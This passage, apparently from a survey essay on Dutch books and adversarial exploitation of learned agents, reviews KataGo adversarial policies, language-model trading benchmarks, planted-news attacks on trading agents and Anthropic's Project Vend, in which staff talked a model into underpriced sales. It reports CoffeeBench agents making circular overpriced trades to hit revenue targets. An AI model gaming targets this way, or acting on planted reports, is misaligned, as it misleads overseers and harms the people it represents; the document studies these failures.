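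With a fair coin, this happens endlessly. In 10,000 tosses, it happens about 20 times on average, so the trader makes about $10 while never risking more than 25 cents of its own money. This isn't a Dutch book in Lewis's sense, because the price might never recover after the first purchase. But a logical inductor must prevent any trader from making unlimited winnings at limited risk, so its price for any sentence must eventually settle down.

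In logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues also replace Reflection with a slightly weaker principle, which avoids cases like the following. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when tomorrow's price for it is below $0.50. Given that tomorrow's price will be $0.40, the sentence is certain to be true, but Reflection requires a probability of 0.4.

Demski finds it unsurprising that a bettor who knows more than the agent can take its money. This is a fair reply if the question is whether the agent is rational, but the agent can still lose money to an opponent that has a copy of it and a faster computer, because that opponent can find out what the agent will conclude before the agent does. The guarantee for logical inductors doesn't cover such an opponent, because it applies only to traders with much less computing power than the algorithm needs.

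### Bettors limited to a few related claims

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) limits how many claims a bettor can combine in a Dutch book. A level-2 bettor can use two related claims, such as a sentence and its negation, or the same claim in two question formats. A level-3 bettor can also use simple arguments that involve three claims. For any fixed level, a computer can check efficiently whether the bettor could profit. Checking for Dutch books of any size is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

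Safety at one level doesn't imply safety at the next. Suppose, for example, that exactly one of A, B and C is true, and an agent prices a $1 bet on each at $0.40. A bettor who trades only two of these bets can't make a sure profit, but one who sells the agent all three collects $1.20 and pays out $1.

Dragonevskiy also proves that a language model can learn its training data perfectly and still be exploitable. Suppose half the data comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first author writes formally 60% of the time, and the second 40%. A model that has learned this data perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in an informal one. A bettor can then buy a bet on the claim at $0.40 in an informal context and sell it at $0.60 in a formal one.

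The model has conditioned correctly on style as evidence of who is writing. In deployment, though, the bettor chooses the style, so it is no longer evidence about the author. More data from the same authors would not correct this.

#### Training against the bettor

Dragonevskiy first measured level-2 and level-3 profits on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For every model, the median profit per unit staked was below 0.05, the threshold set in advance for abandoning the project. Profits were larger when a bettor could trade between two question formats, averaging 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. Dragonevskiy chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence.

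Andrews had proposed penalising incoherence during training. Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by adding the level-2 bettor's profit to the loss. In two of the first four runs, the model became more coherent in ways that made it less accurate. It either gave every claim a probability near 0.5 or became confident regardless of whether the claims were true.

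Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on known facts. The table shows the bettor's profit on new examples, reported as a median for negations and a mean for question formats.

| Training | Sentence and its negation | Two question formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Correct answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Answers and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Answers, accuracy penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

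Accuracy on new facts was 85% with the last method, compared with 83% for training on answers alone. The bettor's profit also fell on some three-claim Dutch books that the model had not trained against. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed, but four later runs with different settings were stable.

An opponent can make little profit even from a model that handles uncertainty badly. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model was almost completely certain of most of its answers, which can make its probabilities coherent even when they are wrong.

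The study tests only bets made at the same time, so it doesn't show whether this training makes a model update coherently. It has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. Dragonevskiy set the success criteria before each experiment but did not file them with an outside registry.

### What ordinary training provides

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on a dataset and usually ends before the model is used. It provides none of the formal guarantees above.

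| Method | Opponents covered | Limit on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on N forecasters | Bettors who follow one of the forecasters | The bettor's money grows at most N-fold |
| Hedge | Any opponent | At most √(T ln N/2) more than the best fixed option |
| Low swap regret | Any opponent, including one with different aims | The opponent's average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value |
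| Logical induction | Efficient traders with limited risk | Finite, but with no fixed maximum |
| Dragonevskiy's training | Bettors who use two related claims | None proven, but lower in tests |

A model trained on many kinds of text may learn to act like a mixture of forecasters, but a low average loss does not limit its loss on each sequence. Suppose its loss is 10 nats higher than the best available forecaster's on one training sequence in a million. This raises its average loss by only 0.00001 nats per sequence. An opponent who can choose the input could present only such sequences and, by betting with the better forecaster's probabilities, multiply their money by about 22,000 on each.

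A developer can still get Hedge's guarantee without retraining any model. Software outside the models can treat their trading decisions as options, add the option of refusing to trade, and adjust the weights as bets settle. The guarantee holds however badly the models perform, because its proof uses only their losses. But the software must calculate what each option would have lost in every round, including the options it gave little weight. If the bets take a year to settle, the software can't use their results to adjust the weights until then.

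## Experiments with learned agents facing adversarial counterparties

Lewis's bettor sees the same evidence as the agent and relies only on the agent's prices and update rule. A real opponent may know more than the agent, control what the agent reads, or practise on a copy of it. Such an opponent can make money even from an agent that conditions perfectly, so losses alone don't show that an agent updates incoherently.

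### Advantages that Lewis's bettor lacks

Suppose the bettor in the barometer example reads the barometer before the agent does. If it has fallen, the bettor buys a unit bet on A for $0.55, which is worth $0.80 by the agent's conditional probability. If it hasn't, the bettor sells the agent the same bet at the same price, when it is worth $0.30. The bettor expects to gain 25 cents either way. The agent is coherent and might still win on any given Saturday.

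A bettor who trades with several agents can sometimes remove this risk. Suppose two agents start with the same prices and both condition, but only one has seen the barometer fall. The bettor buys A from the uninformed agent for $0.55 and sells it to the other for $0.80. Catonini and Lanzani discuss a 2015 theorem by Chen and co-authors about agents who, like these two, share a prior but learn different things. According to the theorem, a bettor who knows what all of them have learned can exploit them as a group unless their new probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In the example, the uninformed agent would raise its price if it saw the other agent's $0.80 and could work out why.

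Traders can also disagree about what the evidence means, as in Morris's 1994 theorem. Catonini and Lanzani add that such a disagreement allows a trade in which one side expects to gain in every state and the other expects to gain after every observation. The agent that misjudged its barometer took the second side of such a trade and lost on average.

An opponent can exploit an agent with true evidence by choosing when to show it. Suppose only the bettor can see the barometer, and shows it to the agent only if it has fallen. The agent prices A at $0.80 if it sees a fall, and otherwise keeps its price at $0.55. Its later prices average $0.675, which is 12.5 cents more than today's price. The bettor makes two trades today and one later:

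- Today, buy a unit bet on A from the agent for $0.55.
- Also today, sell the agent, for $0.125, a bet that pays $0.25 if the barometer falls.
- Later, sell the bet on A back to the agent for $0.80 or $0.55.

The bettor makes 12.5 cents in both cases. As in the Monty Hall problem, the agent should have conditioned on what the other party chose to reveal. It would then have lowered its price to $0.30 when the other party stayed silent.

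A bettor who can fabricate evidence can profit even if the barometer doesn't fall. If the agent raises its price for A to $0.80 whenever it reads a report of a fall, the bettor buys A for $0.55, publishes a false report and sells A back for $0.80. The agent may have conditioned correctly on the report, to which it had given a probability of 0.5, but its model is misspecified because it is wrong about where reports come from. The bettor is certain of the profit, but this isn't a Dutch book, because the agent also thought it possible that no report would appear.

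Opponents may also be able to study the agent in advance. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an attacker can run the victim's neural network on any input but cannot read its parameters. The paper points out that anyone who can run a copy of a system with fixed parameters has this access. It doesn't discuss Dutch books, but the same access would presumably let Lewis's bettor learn the update rule by trying each possible observation on a copy. Nobody can inspect a person's responses this way, and Rescorla doubts that people can reliably detect even one another's present beliefs. A learned agent may therefore fit the theorem's assumption of a known rule better than any human does. The fit is worse if the deployed agent has instructions or memories that the copy lacks, or if it picks its answers at random.

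A learned agent may lose to an opponent because it updates its beliefs incoherently, predicts poorly, has worse information or pursues an objective other than making money. Only the first cause is relevant to the theorem about conditioning.

### Trained opponents in Go

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

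Wang and colleagues trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

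Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that level of search. Against the original program at 10 million visits, the adversary won 72% of games.

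Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they did not beat KataGo by playing Go well. KataGo seems to lose because of poor prediction, since it misjudges a kind of position that it rarely has to handle well when playing itself. Tseng, McLean and colleagues suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that playing only against an identical opponent may have taught KataGo a way of judging groups of stones that fails for rings.

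Game theorists call an agent exploitable to the extent that an opponent using the best reply to it wins more than they would if both sides played perfectly. This differs from a sure loss on bets at the agent's own prices, because a coherent agent can still play badly. To test KataGo's updating, one could check whether its estimated chance of winning drifts predictably in games it simulates against itself. A drift in games against the adversary might show only that KataGo had the wrong model of its opponent.

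#### Attempts at defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. In the first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, a small share of KataGo's training games started from positions that featured the ring attack. In the second, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against KataGo, for nine rounds. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against the defended programs.

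| Defended program | New adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | Offers KataGo a chance to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |

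The defences worked against the attacks that KataGo had trained on. In the nine-round experiment, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training to beat. But adversaries beat KataGo again by making small changes to the shape of the ring that humans handle easily. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. So this kind of training provides nothing like the no-regret guarantees, which cover opponents the learner has never met.

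For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks, so the original type of network can't be the only cause of the weakness.

No later study appears to have produced a version of KataGo that withstands newly trained adversaries. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after months of studying it. But he had a two-stone head start, and he played calmly for territory in the deciding game. The result is evidence about how large a handicap a top human needs, and has little to do with the ring attack or incoherence.

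### Trading against a market

Several groups have let language models trade on prediction markets, where people buy and sell bets on future events. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models each traded with $10,000 of real money on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days. From 9 February to 9 March 2026, they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, another exchange, where they could choose their own markets.

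The models traded on both exchanges, so a general fault in how they update can't easily explain such a large difference. Their choice of markets may matter more, although incoherence could still have contributed to the losses on Kalshi. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) separates an agent's forecast from its decision about what to trade, and points out that *Prediction Arena* tests the two together. An agent with good forecasts can lose money by betting too much or trading at bad prices.

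*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replayed four past markets on the price of bitcoin, the temperature in New York and American football. It compared a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, with random trading and a simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average.

| Trader | Contracts traded | Total result | Result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2,077 | –$110.62 | –5.3 cents |
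| Random trading | 83 | –$5.13 | –6.2 cents |
| Simple rule | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3 cents |

The model lost slightly less per contract than random trading did, but it traded 25 times as much. Its losses probably came from poor prediction and too much trading. Four markets are a small sample, and the simple rule made almost all its profit on bitcoin, where the model had its largest loss.

Prediction and information also seem to matter in the stock market. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six language-model agents on historical prices and headlines. A rule that followed price trends made more money than any of them, though some beat a fund that tracks the US market. The agents bought the stocks whose news they scored highest, but those scores had no predictive value, and the agents earned just as much without headlines. One reason is that they received the news too late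 to profit from it.

The other traders in these markets were not choosing bets to exploit a particular agent's update rule. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much Lewis's bettor could win.

### When the opponent supplies the news

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) considers an attacker who can add false stories to a trading agent's news but cannot alter the agent. The agent is meant to treat news as evidence and act on it, so it can obey all its rules and still benefit the attacker. An attacker who trades first can profit from any predictable change in the agent's behavior, without needing to cause a particular trade.

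*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) used historical market data to test how planted social-media posts affect systems that combine several language models. A limited number of plausible posts sharply reduced the systems' Sharpe ratios, which measure returns relative to their variability. Some ways of organising the models reduced the damage. The study also measured how far the posts shifted the models' assessments, but a large shift doesn't show incoherence, because a coherent agent that trusts its sources should change its mind when they report something important.

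In these attacks, the agent gives a planted report the weight that a genuine one would deserve. It has worse information than its opponent and a poor model of how reports are produced. The fabricated barometer report worked the same way, and the agent in that example may have conditioned correctly.

The same news can also affect models differently, because they respond differently to prices. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested three models on 108 market snapshots, running each model three times per snapshot. In each snapshot, the model held 300 shares and could see what it had paid for them. Without a headline, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. When its shares were worth less than it had paid, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold after a 6% fall in 89% of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash bought after falls in up to 67% of cases when its position was new, but sold in up to 33% when it was losing money.

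The price an agent paid for a stock is no evidence of where the stock will go next, and it shouldn't affect a trader who values money linearly. DeepSeek's and Gemini's sales may therefore reflect a flawed objective, such as one that favors getting out of losing positions, though they might also reflect a mistaken forecast. Models that sell after a fall can amplify a crash that began elsewhere. A model that ignores prices can't amplify a crash in this way, but a false headline could still lead it to start one.

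The study also tested the models on hoaxes, some of them well known. Resistance to a well-known hoax is weak evidence of safety, because the model may recognise the hoax from its training data and an attacker would write a new one.

### Shops, bargaining and simulated firms

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

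The employees could have obtained the discount without changing the model's estimate of the cubes' value. Even with an accurate estimate, the model could have agreed if it gave more weight to pleasing customers than to profit. The Decoder reports that such agents are often too friendly and lack business sense, which suggests a flawed objective.

A second phase used newer models, added tools such as a customer database, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that these changes largely eliminated loss-making weeks, but people could still manipulate the model. Because the models and tools changed together and Anthropic kept adjusting the system, it is hard to attribute the improvement to any one change.

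Bargaining raises similar difficulties. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods on behalf of people at the company, without consulting them once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and people exchanged goods based on only one of them. An agent in such a market might get a bad deal without updating incoherently, because it misjudged what the other side would pay or gave in too easily.

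*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market from product search to payment. Language models represent both customers and businesses, and researchers can measure how much each side gains and how vulnerable it is to manipulation. A customer's gains could fall because its agent considered too few offers or believed a false claim, so researchers could not conclude from a lower score alone that the agent revised its beliefs incorrectly.

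*CoffeeBench* (2026) provides a clearer case of a flawed objective. Two simulated coffee roasters each had a revenue target of $20,000. GPT-6 Astra, running one of them, proposed that they swap 30 kg lots of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, although consumers would pay at most $30. Each roaster would have recorded $30,000 of revenue without becoming any richer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the offer, but when GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, the trades went ahead. Two copies of Astra also made circular trades under a profit target if the accounts did not revalue stock at the end of the period, which let the overpriced coffee stay on the books at its purchase price. The targets rewarded these trades, so the agents did not need mistaken beliefs about coffee to make them.

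An agent with inconsistent preferences could also lose money without changing its beliefs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model's choices form a cycle, a counterparty could use a money pump to extract wealth from the person the model represents. It finds that models' preferences depend on how the options are presented.

### Betting against a language model's prices

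No published experiment appears to have had a bettor trade repeatedly against a language model's prices as the model updates them on new evidence. The guaranteed profits in *Dutch Books for Language Models* are hypothetical, because nobody can trade at the models' stated probabilities.

Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that new information can create opportunities for a bettor. GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities for a stock's next return conflicted more when the prompt named the company, and much more when it also included a real headline about the stock. The bettor could exploit these conflicts using only prices posted after the headline. The guaranteed profit also rose by 0.0024 per unit staked when Andrews and Sarkar added more complicated questions, about the joint behaviour of two stocks.

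Dragonevskiy found that a bettor's guaranteed profit also depends on the subject of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave almost perfectly coherent answers about capital cities and about which of two people was older. But on questions about mountain heights and river lengths, the median guaranteed profit was between 0.43 and 0.48 per unit staked.

Dragonevskiy also trained a small neural network to act as the bettor, which is the closest existing experiment to a live opponent. In each round, the network divided its budget among eight sets of bets on a smaller Qwen model's probabilities. Four could form Dutch books, and four were decoys that combined unrelated claims. The network received the prices and surface features such as negation, but no labels showing which sets were genuine. The share of its budget placed on the genuine sets rose from about 50% to 75%.

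Training the language model against this network reduced the profit from differences between question formats as much as training against exactly calculated bets had. The network and the model adapted to each other over many rounds, but each Dutch book used prices from a single moment. The model's prices changed because training altered its parameters, not because it received new evidence about the claims.
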